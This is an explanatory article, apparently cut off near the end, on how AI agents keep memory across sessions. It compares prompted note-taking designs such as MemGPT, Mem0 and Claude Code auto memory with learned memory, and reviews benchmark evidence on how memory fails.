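# Prompted and learned memory in AI agents

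## What does it mean for an agent's memory to be prompted or learned?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads some text, calls a tool (such as a search, a file edit or a test run), reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Agent memory is whatever lets an agent carry information from one stretch of work to the next, such as a user's preferences, a decision from last week or a repair that failed. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) explains that agents need it because the underlying models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing after producing an answer.

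Most agents get around this by keeping notes. The software around the model gives it a folder or database and instructions to write down what seems worth keeping and to look there later. The model itself does not change. Researchers have also begun to train models to remember better, and some try to store the experience in the model itself. All of this research is called "learned memory", though the approaches are quite different.

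### Why a model keeps nothing between calls

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To generate text, software converts the input into numbers and runs them through the weights to produce one word at a time. This doesn't change the weights, so any result from one call is lost afterward unless something saves the text.

Even an ordinary conversation works this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so their programs must resend the whole conversation with each request. A chatbot can refer at the tenth turn to something from the first because the latest request includes the first turn. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes how the memory features of commercial chatbots similarly insert summaries of earlier chats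 next to the new prompt, which produces "the appearance of persistent state in a fundamentally stateless architecture".

A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) compares the window to human working memory because both have a limited capacity. Longer windows help only up to a point, so it still matters what goes in them. Du notes that a model spreads its attention over everything in the window and recalls material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from either end.

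The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and stores its files. A model only produces text, so to save a file it writes a request, and the harness carries it out. The memory store is the files or database, outside the model, where the results are kept from one session to the next. A session is one running transcript of messages and tool calls. If the transcript outgrows the context window, many harnesses replace its earlier parts with a summary so that work can continue. This is called compaction.

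Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that seem to run all day but are idle most of the time. An event starts the agent, which works within a session, saves information about what happened, and stops. The continuity a user notices comes from that saved information.

### The agent loop with memory

Du writes the loop as two equations. The first gives the agent's action:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

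Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, which might be a user's message or the output of a tool. $M_t$ is the whole content of memory at that step. The reading function $R$ takes the memory and the current input and returns the part of memory relevant to that input, perhaps two notes out of three hundred. $g_t$ is the agent's current goals. The policy $\pi$ turns all of this into an action $a_t$, such as a reply or a command. In practice the policy is the language model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.

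The second equation gives the new memory:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

$o_t$ is the feedback from the environment, such as an error message, and $r_t$ is any signal of how well things went. The update rule $U$ takes the old memory and what has just happened and returns the memory for the next step. Du stresses that a good update rule should also summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and sometimes delete, rather than only add lines at the bottom.

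$M$ has a time subscript and $\theta$ does not because the memory changes from step to step while the weights stay fixed.

Du also connects the equations to an older theory, the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting without seeing the whole situation. An agent in that model chooses its actions based on a "belief state", a running summary of its history. The ideal summary keeps everything that would change the agent's choice. Memory serves the same purpose for a language-model agent, though more messily, so a memory is good to the extent that the agent acts as well as it would with its entire history in view.

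Suppose a coding agent is working on a shop's billing software. On Monday a user asks it to fix a rounding error in the invoices. The memory store is empty, so $R$ returns nothing. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, and forty of them fail with the message "customer not found". After a long search, it discovers that the tests expect a database already filled, or "seeded", with sample customers by a script in the project. It runs the script and the tests pass. It then asks the harness to add a line to a notes file, so $M$ now contains one note: seed the database before running the tests, or they will fail with "customer not found".

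On Thursday the user starts a new session and asks for a discount field. The context window holds nothing from Monday, but the harness puts the notes file into the input. The model reads the line, seeds the database, runs the tests and starts on the discount field. Without the note, it would have repeated the search or, worse, changed forty tests that were never broken. Du describes a similar case, in which a debugging assistant without memory retries on Monday the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday. Real coding agents work much like the invented one. According to Anthropic, every session of Claude Code, its coding agent, begins with a fresh context window, and two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself.

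Writing, storing, reading and acting all had to go right. The agent could have recorded the wrong lesson on Monday, that the tests were unreliable. It could have put the right lesson in a file that no later session opens, or read it on Thursday and still run the tests without a seed. If a colleague later changes the tests so that they seed themselves, the note is no longer needed and should be removed. Mistakes can also compound, because the notes shape the decisions that produce the next notes. In Du's words, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

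### Who decides what to remember

A memory policy is the rule for deciding what to write, change, delete and read. In the equations, it is $R$ and $U$ together. Du thinks who sets this rule may be the most consequential and least discussed part of the design.

Programmers can write the rule in code, for example to fetch the five notes most similar to the request or to delete every record after ninety days. Such rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they take no account of content. The ninety-day rule would delete the seeding note on day ninety-one, no matter how often it had been useful.

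The alternative is to leave the choice to the model. In prompted memory, the policy comes from instructions to a model that was not trained to manage memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a typical arrangement, in which the harness adds a short description of each memory store to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the input) and the model reads and writes with ordinary tool calls. According to Du, how well this works depends on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the prompt documents the memory operations.

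Models that use prompted memory are "not trained for that job" in the sense that they haven't been trained on the consequences of their memory actions. For example, whether a note written on Monday helped on Thursday never affects the weights. These models have had plenty of other training, including in following instructions, which prompted memory depends on. Developers don't always disclose how they trained a model, so it can be hard to tell from outside whether its memory is prompted or learned.

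### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains a model further, after its main training, on a smaller set of examples. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to make similar outputs more likely. To teach note-taking this way, a developer would collect sessions that contain good notes and train the model to produce similar ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns by attempting a task, usually many times, and doesn't need examples to copy. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The score is called the reward, or an outcome reward if it depends only on whether the final task succeeded. Outcome rewards are hard to use for training memory because an agent may have written thirty notes before it succeeds, and the success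 doesn't show which of them helped. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of the matrices, or tables of numbers, that they form. It replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With thin matrices of width 16, the correction has 131,072, which is less than one percent as many. A developer can attach the correction to the model or remove it, and LoRA works with reinforcement learning as well as with fine-tuning on examples.

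### Three things called learned memory

A learned memory policy comes from training a model on the consequences of its memory actions. In the billing example, the developer would have the agent do a Monday task and then a Thursday task, with a reward that depends on the Thursday task. Over many such pairs, attempts that recorded setup steps would tend to score better, and training would strengthen the habit of recording them. Du's survey describes one such system, Agentic Memory, whose model learned to summarise its intermediate results before the context window filled up. The trained policy can also be held in models separate from the agent that does the work. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models of two billion weights each, one to revise lessons after each attempt and the other to organise them, and leaves the working agent's weights unchanged. In either design,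 the seeding fact is still kept in the memory store, where a person can open, correct or delete it.

Training can also improve only the reading, $R$, and leave $U$ unchanged. In Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), one agent writes notes about a body of documents, such as the files of a synthetic law firm, and a second model learns to answer questions with their help, using reinforcement learning with LoRA. The harness, notes and system prompt stay fixed during training, and the trained model never writes a note. Its reward combines accuracy with a penalty for cost. The model gets better at choosing which notes to open and recognizing when it needs to consult the original documents.

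Weight memory is experience stored by changing the model's own parameters, or weights. In the billing project, a developer or an automatic process fine-tunes the model on Monday's transcript until it seeds the project's database without a note to remind it. Because the weights now change over time, $\theta$ needs its own time subscript. Du grants that this is the most seamless kind of memory, since the model already has the knowledge, but finds it hard to inspect (where in the weights is a user's birthday?), hard to delete from and expensive to update.

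These are easy to confuse because they all change some model's weights. One way to tell them apart is to imagine deleting the memory store. An agent with prompted memory loses the seeding rule. So does an agent with a learned memory policy, though it should be more likely to write the rule down the next time it meets the problem. The model with the trained reading skill also loses the rule, but it should use new notes well once someone supplies them. Only the agent with weight memory still seeds the database. If the store is kept and a newer model replaces the old one, the text notes carry over, but anything in the old model's weights has to be trained again.

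In practice, these categories can overlap. A model trained for a long time on questions about one law firm could learn facts about the firm as well as how to read notes well. Engram tested something close to this by heavily editing the notes after training. The trained model still did better than the untrained one, which suggests that it had mostly learned how to use notes rather than their contents.

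### How usage varies

Papers disagree on how much of this counts as memory. The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes text stores, databases, model weights, LoRA-type add-ons and even key-value caches, the intermediate results that a model keeps while it works through a text and that may last no longer than a session. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as an external store between the model's frozen knowledge and a changing environment, which excludes memory held in weights.

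Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also defines memory narrowly, as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps across sessions. It excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction, as 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, notes. By this definition the seeding note is memory, but fine-tuning a model to seed the database doesn't give it memory, however reliably it then does so. Han and colleagues would count both as memory.

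A second set of terms, borrowed from cognitive science, classifies memories by content. The record of what happened on Monday is episodic memory, the general rule about seeding is semantic memory, and a saved script that does the seeding is procedural memory. These categories do not distinguish prompted from learned memory, because all three kinds can be stored in a text file and written by either a prompted or a trained model.

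The differences in wording matter most when someone reports that learned memory beats notes. They may have compared a trained note-writer with an untrained one, where both sides use notes, or a model with new weights with a folder of text. A result from one comparison is poor evidence for the other.

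## How does prompted memory work today?

Every prompted memory system also contains a good deal of ordinary code. Fixed rules usually decide when to ask the model for a note, how many old notes to fetch and how much text to load. The prompt guides the model on whatever the rules leave open. Designs differ mostly in how they divide the work between the rules and the prompt.

### Early designs

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character has a "memory stream", a list of everything it perceives, down to entries like "The refrigerator is empty". The software records every observation, so writing to memory takes no judgement. Reading from it is harder because the list soon grows too long to show the model.

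Before a character acts, the software therefore scores every record in the list:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by half a percent for each hour of game time since the software last retrieved the record, so after a week it is about 0.43. Relevance is how close the record's embedding is to the embedding of the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists.

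Only the importance score needs a prompt. When the software saves a record, it prompts the model to rate the record's "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10, where 1 is like brushing one's teeth and 10 is like a break-up. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush on a date 8.

The software rescales the three numbers to run from 0 to 1, adds them with every weight $\alpha$ set to 1, and gives the model as many of the top-scoring records as will fit. Suppose a student is discussing a chemistry test. A record of this morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. A teacher's remark from last week about what the test covers might score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.8, so it ranks higher.

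The model rates each record's importance before anyone knows what the record will be needed for. Poignancy is sensible to rate for characters in a simulated small town, but a note about seeding a database would presumably score about as low as brushing teeth.

A second set of prompts turns observations into general conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software gives the model the latest 100 records and prompts it for three questions they could answer. It searches the stream for each question, then prompts the model for five insights, with the numbers of the records that support them. This happened two or three times per game day. When the researchers asked one character, Klaus, whom he would spend an hour with, he picked the neighbour he passed most often if he had no reflections, but picked Maria,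 who shares his interest in research, if he had them. The software stores reflections in the same stream and never deletes anything.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use this three-part score.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) has the model do much more of the work of managing memory. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window serves as the small memory and holds the instructions, a limited block of notes about the user and the agent's role, and a queue of recent messages. Outside it are two databases, one with every message ever sent and one for anything else the model saves.

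The system prompt describes these stores and lists the functions for searching and editing them, and the model decides when to call one. When the context window is about 70% full, the software automatically inserts a warning so the model can save what it needs. At 100%, the software removes perhaps half of the window's contents and replaces them with a summary. The removed messages remain in the database, where the model can find them later by searching.

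Prompted memory depends a good deal on how the instructions are worded. In a test where one lookup led to another, Packer and colleagues told the model, in capital letters, not to stop searching until it had checked that it had reached the end of the chain.

In another test, MemGPT with GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5% of questions about earlier chats, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 alone had only a summary of those chats, while MemGPT could search the full record. The test is good evidence that a searchable record works better than a summary, but weak evidence about how well the model takes notes. The chats totaled only about sixty messages, so a current model could read them in full.

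The idea that an agent should manage its own memory has lasted. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* includes the memory files in today's coding agents among the systems that developed from this idea.

### Extraction systems

In MemGPT, the same model both holds the conversation and takes notes. In extraction systems, the harness makes a separate model call after each exchange, only to extract facts, so the agent doesn't have to remember to take notes.

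*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied version. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, the software builds a prompt from the two new messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation. The model returns a list of facts from the new messages, using the older material to work out what "it" or "the other one" refers to.

A second step decides what each fact does to the store. The software uses embeddings to find the ten existing memories most similar to the new fact and shows them to the model, which chooses one of four operations:

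- ADD stores the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE adds detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store alone.

The model chooses among the four operations, but a fixed rule chooses the ten candidates, so the model can repair a contradiction only if similarity search finds the old memory. Suppose the store contains "lives in New York" and the user mentions a move to San Francisco. The model should notice the conflict and choose DELETE for the old address. Read literally, the published pseudocode then never adds the new address, though the real system presumably did. When the user later asks a question, similarity search picks the memories to show without a model call.

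*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses model calls to organise notes rather than prune them. Its design borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping small index cards that refer to one another. The software saves the original text of each interaction, and a first prompt has the model add keywords, tags and a sentence of context. The software then finds the most similar old notes, usually ten, and a second prompt has the model choose which to link to the new one. A third prompt lets the model rewrite the context, keywords and tags of those old notes in light of the new one.

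That third step changes what future searches will find, because a note's embedding covers its keywords and tags as well as its text. A careless rewrite could keep searches from finding a good note, even though the note would still be stored because A-MEM has no delete step.

Mem0 has since dropped its second model call. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the call was slow and sometimes overwrote key details or deleted facts that mattered later. The new version makes one call, which only adds to the store. Both addresses now stay there, so the system can work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York. A variant in the 2025 paper, which stored facts as a graph of people, places and relationships, already kept outdated relationships and marked them as invalid.

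The company reports that its score on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 92.5. This isn't a clean test of whether deleting was a mistake, because the same release also changed search to combine similarity of meaning with keyword and name matching, and made the system record what the assistant says ("I've booked your flight for March 3"), which the old one often ignored.

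The new system still has to deal with outdated facts, but it now does so at reading time, when it has to rank San Francisco above New York. On a test with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of history, its weakest category was resolving contradictions, where it scored 35.7. The store also keeps growing. Mem0's *Platform* guide for existing customers suggests expiry dates or a periodic clean-up for anyone who needs to limit its size.

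### Notes in files

Coding agents mostly keep memory in ordinary text files instead of using extraction pipelines and embeddings. The model opens and edits these files with the same tools it uses on code.

In Claude Code, people write instructions in CLAUDE.md files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* suggests using them for build commands, coding conventions and other things a user would otherwise have to repeat. An organisation, a team and a user can each have their own, and the harness joins them at the start of a session. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows long ones less reliably.

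The harness passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a message after the system prompt, so Claude treats the instructions as context and may not always follow them. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. For anything that must always happen, such as a check before every commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

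Claude's own notes come from a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. It saves four kinds of notes, covering the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information such as an issue tracker. Claude skips anything it could work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers, and decides what else to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation.

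It's unclear whether the seeding note from the billing project would pass. The script is in the project, so an agent could in principle work the fact out from the code, and Anthropic lists debugging fixes among the things Claude skips. But Monday's search was long, and one of Anthropic's own examples of something a user might ask Claude to remember is that the tests need a local database running. Another version of Anthropic's page lists build commands and debugging insights among the uses of auto memory, and under that wording the seeding note would almost certainly be saved. The same model could therefore remember different things because of a few words of policy.

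Auto memory has an index file, MEMORY.md, with one line for each memory, and the details are in separate files. At the start of every session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. That allows about 125 characters a line for an index of 200 memories. The harness doesn't load the detailed files, so Claude has to open them when a line in the index looks relevant, and it may not open a useful file if the line is vague.

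If the index is close to the limit, the harness reminds Claude to shorten it by merging or dropping old entries. If it is over, the harness still saves the file but returns an error, because the next session will not load anything past the cut-off. The limit is fixed, but Claude chooses what to cut. The notes themselves stay until Claude or the user edits or deletes them, although the harness does delete old session transcripts. It also stamps many notes with the time of the last change, which helps Claude judge in a later session whether to trust them.

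OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar division in Codex, its coding agent. Teams put rules that must always apply in a file called AGENTS.md, and Codex can keep its own notes as a supplement. According to *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (2026), without these notes, a correction made mid-session, such as an instruction not to use a certain function in production code, is lost when the session ends.

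Codex's notes are off by default, unlike Claude Code's, and Codex writes them in the background. Once a session has been idle for a while, a model extracts useful material from it, unless the session was very short. Another model call then consolidates the results across sessions, and the user can choose a different model for each step. Rewriting stored notes between sessions is also called dreaming. Codex removes secrets from what it generates, and users can exclude sessions that used web search or outside tools.

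*Memory Writing Agent*, a copy of the consolidation prompt, lists the goals given to the model in the second call. Future agents should understand the user without repeated instructions, solve similar tasks with fewer tool calls, reuse proven workflows and avoid "known landmines". The model has to guess which notes will help with these goals. It writes a folder with a short summary file, which Codex always loads, and more detailed files. The consolidation step also follows a fixed rule to ignore memories that have gone unused for longer than a set number of days.

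When a background model writes memories after a session, they can reflect how the whole session turned out, while Claude may save a note in the middle of a task that later goes wrong. But if a user starts a new Codex session straight away, the lesson from the last one may not be available yet.

### One conversation and one prompt

An extraction prompt can be quite short. This one is invented, but it resembles real ones:

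> Read the conversation and list the facts that will be useful in later sessions. Write each fact as one short sentence that makes sense on its own. Leave out small talk and temporary details. Do not record passwords. If there is nothing worth keeping, return an empty list.

Suppose the owner of the billing software asks the agent for a spreadsheet of October's invoices. The owner says it is for Marta, the accountant, who likes dates written with the day before the month. The owner is on a train with a bad connection, and mentions that short answers would help. While making the spreadsheet, the agent discovers that the software has counted a refund twice. The owner asks it not to touch the refund code until Sam is back, so the agent corrects the total by hand, only in the spreadsheet, and tells the owner.

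The harness runs the prompt and includes the whole conversation. The model determines everything in the table below.

| In the conversation | One reasonable note | Another reasonable result | What the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta likes the day first | "Marta, the accountant, wants the day first in dates." | "The user wants the day first in dates." | Whose preference it is and how far it extends |
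| Short answers, because of the train | Nothing | "The user prefers short answers." | Whether this is a temporary detail or a lasting taste |
| The refund counted twice | "The billing software can count a refund twice." | Nothing, since the fault is there to find in the code | Whether one case supports a general fact, and whether a fact the agent could find again is useful |
| No changes to the refund code until Sam is back | "Do not change the refund code until Sam returns." | Nothing | Whether an instruction that will expire is temporary |
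| The total corrected by hand | "October's spreadsheet has a manual correction that the software lacks." | Nothing | Whether the agent's own actions count as facts |

The instructions allow every result in the table, but some would still cause trouble. Without the refund instruction, the agent might "fix" Sam's code the next morning. Keeping the instruction can cause trouble too, because the note has no date and an agent reading it in March can't tell whether Sam is back.

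In a system like the 2025 version of Mem0, the notes then go to the second call. Suppose the store already contains "The user wants the year first in dates." If the first call wrote that Marta wants the day first, the two notes are compatible and the model should choose ADD. If it wrote that the *user* wants the day first, they conflict, and the model may delete a correct preference. The second call receives only the new note and similar memories, so it can't check the conversation.

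Two weeks later, the owner asks for "the November file for Marta". Similarity search has a good chance of finding a note that names Marta. The other version mentions neither Marta nor spreadsheets, so it may not rank high enough to reach the model.

Developers can narrow these choices. Mem0's *Introduction to Custom Fact Extraction Prompt* advises them to specify what to extract and to include examples. In its customer-support example, a remark about the weather should produce an empty list. Mem0 also warns that broad prompts let in unrelated facts, and recommends testing a prompt on real transcripts. A developer could, for example, add a sentence telling the model to keep temporary instructions and record when they expire. That would settle the case of Sam, at least when someone mentions a date, but the owner's next conversation will bring up something else that the prompt doesn't cover.

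### Who decides in each design

*Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of twelve memory systems. Eleven use embeddings for retrieval. Only five have an operation for filtering out old or redundant memories, and not all of those use a prompt for it. MemoryBank, for instance, weakens memories over time using a formula based on the human forgetting curve. These systems mostly use fixed rules to read memories, and many hardly delete any. Coding agents let the model decide more about what to read and delete.

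| Design | What to write | What to read | What to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | A rule saves every observation; prompts add reflections | A formula, which includes the model's importance rating | Nothing |
| MemGPT | The model, by tool call; a rule saves every message | The model, by searching; its block of notes is always in view | The model edits its notes; a rule moves old messages out of the window |
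| Mem0 (2025) | An extraction prompt | Similarity search | A second model call |
| Mem0 (2026) | An extraction prompt | A formula that combines meaning, keywords and names | The developer, if anyone |
| A-MEM | A rule saves each interaction; prompts add labels and links | Similarity search | Nothing, though a prompt can rewrite labels |
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | People | A rule loads the files | People |
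| Claude Code, auto memory | Claude | A rule loads the start of the index; Claude opens the other files | Claude or the user |
| Codex memories | Background model calls, on sessions that a rule selects | A rule loads the summary; Codex can search the rest | A rule for unused memories, the consolidation call, or the user |

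## Where does prompted memory fail?

A note helps only if the agent records the right lesson, keeps the details through later rewriting, finds the note, acts on it, and removes it once it stops being true. Prompted memory can fail at each step. The billing agent could have recorded the wrong lesson, ignored the right one, or kept seeding the database after the tests no longer needed it. A background pass might shorten "seed the database before running the tests" to "seed the database before starting work", which loses the connection to the tests. A similarity search on Thursday's request, which is about a discount field, might rank the seeding note too low to load it.

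A user can rarely tell which of these happened, because the tests usually just fail again. Someone has to open the store and the transcript to check whether the right note exists, whether it reached the model, and whether it was still true.

### Writing the wrong thing

Nobody can grade a note when the agent writes it, because its value depends on tasks that haven't come up yet. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) lists three ways a sensible-looking lesson can fail later. It may rely on information the agent won't have next time, it may not fit the next task, or the environment may change. For example, an agent could write "check the totals against the expected values in the test output", which is good advice only when a failing test prints those values.

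Keeping the same reader and changing the model that writes the notes is one way to measure how many errors come from the writing. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory product, does this on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, answered 79.7% of the questions correctly from notes by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did worse with its own notes. Eywa's developers had a reason to hope for this result, because their design puts the effort into writing so that reading takes little compute. Still, the reader was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the better notes.

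### Losing detail

Most systems eventually shorten their notes to save space or merge lessons from several sessions. In the survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its lessons. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles and had it write general lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it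 updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, so the researchers ran the whole experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one round of updating lessons, and 38.5% after ten. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which biases the comparison slightly against memory. But that can't explain the drop from the first round to the tenth, because the model was using memory in both.

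Zhang and colleagues also examined the lessons and found that the model had grouped puzzles that had no rule in common and had dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The shortened seeding note is missing its condition too. "Seed the database before starting work" is harmless on a test machine, but on the shop's live system it would add sample customers to the real ones.

Stronger models have the same problem. The researchers gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the ability to revise and delete it, and had it work through 400 steps of puzzles. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, but with memory it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both improved at first but finished at or below their starting scores.

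### Failing to find the note

Much of the evidence on retrieval comes from LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024), a set of only ten conversations. To produce them, two language models, each with a persona and a timeline of events in its character's life, chatted with each other. People then checked the conversations for consistency (*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, 2026). The conversations average about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each (*AMA*, 2026).

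LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about these conversations, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Researchers usually leave out the 446 adversarial ones, which are meant to lure a system into a wrong answer, and so lose a useful check on whether it makes up memories. Of the other 1,540 questions, 841 need a single passage and 282 need several. Another 321 are about time, such as the order of two events, and 96 are open-ended and also draw on general knowledge. A current model could easily read a whole conversation at once, so LoCoMo tests memory only if researchers limit how much text the model sees.

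Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, used these 1,540 questions to separate the effects of how memories are written from the effects of how they are retrieved. They tried three ways of writing memories. The simplest stored the raw conversation in three-turn pieces, without using a model. Another stored extracted facts, as Mem0's 2025 design does. The third, modelled on MemGPT, used a model to summarise each session in a paragraph.

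They combined each of these with three retrieval methods. Keyword search (BM25) scores an entry by the words it shares with the question, and embedding search scores it by similarity in meaning. The hybrid method collects candidates from both and has a stronger model, GPT-5.2, pick the best. GPT-5-mini answered every question from the top five entries, and another model call graded the answers. The table shows the percentage GPT-5-mini got right.

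| | Keyword search | Embedding search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Average | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.2 |

The averages range from 57.1% to 77.2% across retrieval methods, a gap of 20 points. Across ways of writing to memory, they range from 66.3% for extracted facts to 72.7% for raw conversation, a gap of about six points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that better retrieval helps more than more sophisticated ways of writing to memory.

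This weakens the case for blaming bad memory on the prompt that writes the notes. In this test, a developer could get better answers by keeping the transcript and dropping the extraction prompt. Wrong answers are also more likely to come from the search returning the wrong entries than from the model misreading the right ones.

The results don't rule out the writing step as a source of failure, though. Most of the 20-point gap comes from keyword search, which few current memory systems use alone. Hybrid search beats embedding search by only 3.8 points on average. A system that extracts facts and searches by embedding, the most common arrangement, scores 72.2%. Adding hybrid search would raise that to 77.3%, while storing the raw conversation instead of facts would raise it to 77.9%. Yuan and colleagues estimate that writing affects scores by three to eight points, but within each column of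 their results the best and worst ways of writing are 7.8 to 13.3 points apart.

They also classified the errors. What they call retrieval failure affected between 11% and 46% of all questions, depending on the combination. The category includes cases where the search missed a useful entry and cases where no entry had enough detail to answer the question. With the best search method, these failures affected 11.4% of questions for raw conversation, 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. Raw conversation leaves nothing out, so much of that increase probably comes from details the writer left out.

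The study used one answering model and one benchmark, and Yuan and colleagues expect raw text to lose some of its lead when the model can read less. The results don't show how well a model can pick the one useful line from a day of debugging, because the winning method doesn't have to pick.

### Finding the note and not acting on it

Yuan and colleagues found few failures of this kind. The model answered 4% to 8% of questions wrongly despite having at least one relevant entry in its prompt, and its answer contradicted the entries in about 1% of questions or fewer.

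But a LoCoMo question makes clear what information is needed to answer it, while requests in real work often don't. Suppose the billing agent has the note "Do not change the refund code until Sam returns", and the owner writes, "October's total is wrong again, please sort it out." The request doesn't mention Sam or refunds, so the agent has to notice for itself that the obvious fix, changing the refund code, would violate the note.

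*Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends LoCoMo to cases like this, where a good answer has to respect something the user said earlier. It varies the length of the conversation and tests 100 cases of each kind of memory. The model's recall of single facts held up as conversations grew, but its recall of events scattered over time declined steadily, and its ability to apply earlier constraints collapsed. A system could therefore score well on factual recall and still ignore Sam's note in a long session.

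Coding agents may be more exposed to this failure than chatbots. Claude Code, for example, loads its main instructions whether or not they are relevant to the task. Those instructions don't need to be retrieved, but Claude may still not follow them.

### Keeping a note after it has become false

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a correct note becomes outdated. A simulated agent works through 160 tasks, choosing a tool for each. A hidden setting determines which tool works, and the agent learns only whether its choice succeeded. For a while, the same tool keeps working for the same kind of task, so an agent that remembers its successes does well. Then the setting flips without notice. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times and compared success rates during the flipped phase.

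In that phase, an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9% of tasks. An agent with append-only memory, which adds notes and never removes any, succeeded on 21.0%. An agent that retired notes when the evidence contradicted them succeeded on 95.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a memory in which a new success overwrites the old note, and it did no better than append-only, at 21.0%. The agent followed the old note and used the old tool, which failed. Because the agent wrote notes only after successes, the false note stayed.

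Their own system, TEPA, counts failures as well. Each note has a key for the kind of task it covers, a count $s$ of the times later evidence agreed with it and a count $f$ of the times it didn't. From these the software estimates how reliable the note is:

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires a note when $q$ drops below 0.3 and the note has at least five observations. This rule would be slow by itself, since a note with ten successes would need 25 failures before $q$ fell to 11/37, or 0.297. So TEPA also retires a note if its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes for that key. Retired notes go into an archive that a person can inspect but the agent's normal searches don't reach. TEPA failed 5% of tasks, mostly the first few after the flip, before enough contrary evidence had come in.

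It may seem odd that memory can be worse than nothing, since an agent could always ignore it. Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when it happens. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the search returns the false note, $\eta$ the probability that the agent follows it, and $b$ the amount by which the notes that are still true raise the success rate. Memory does worse than no memory when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

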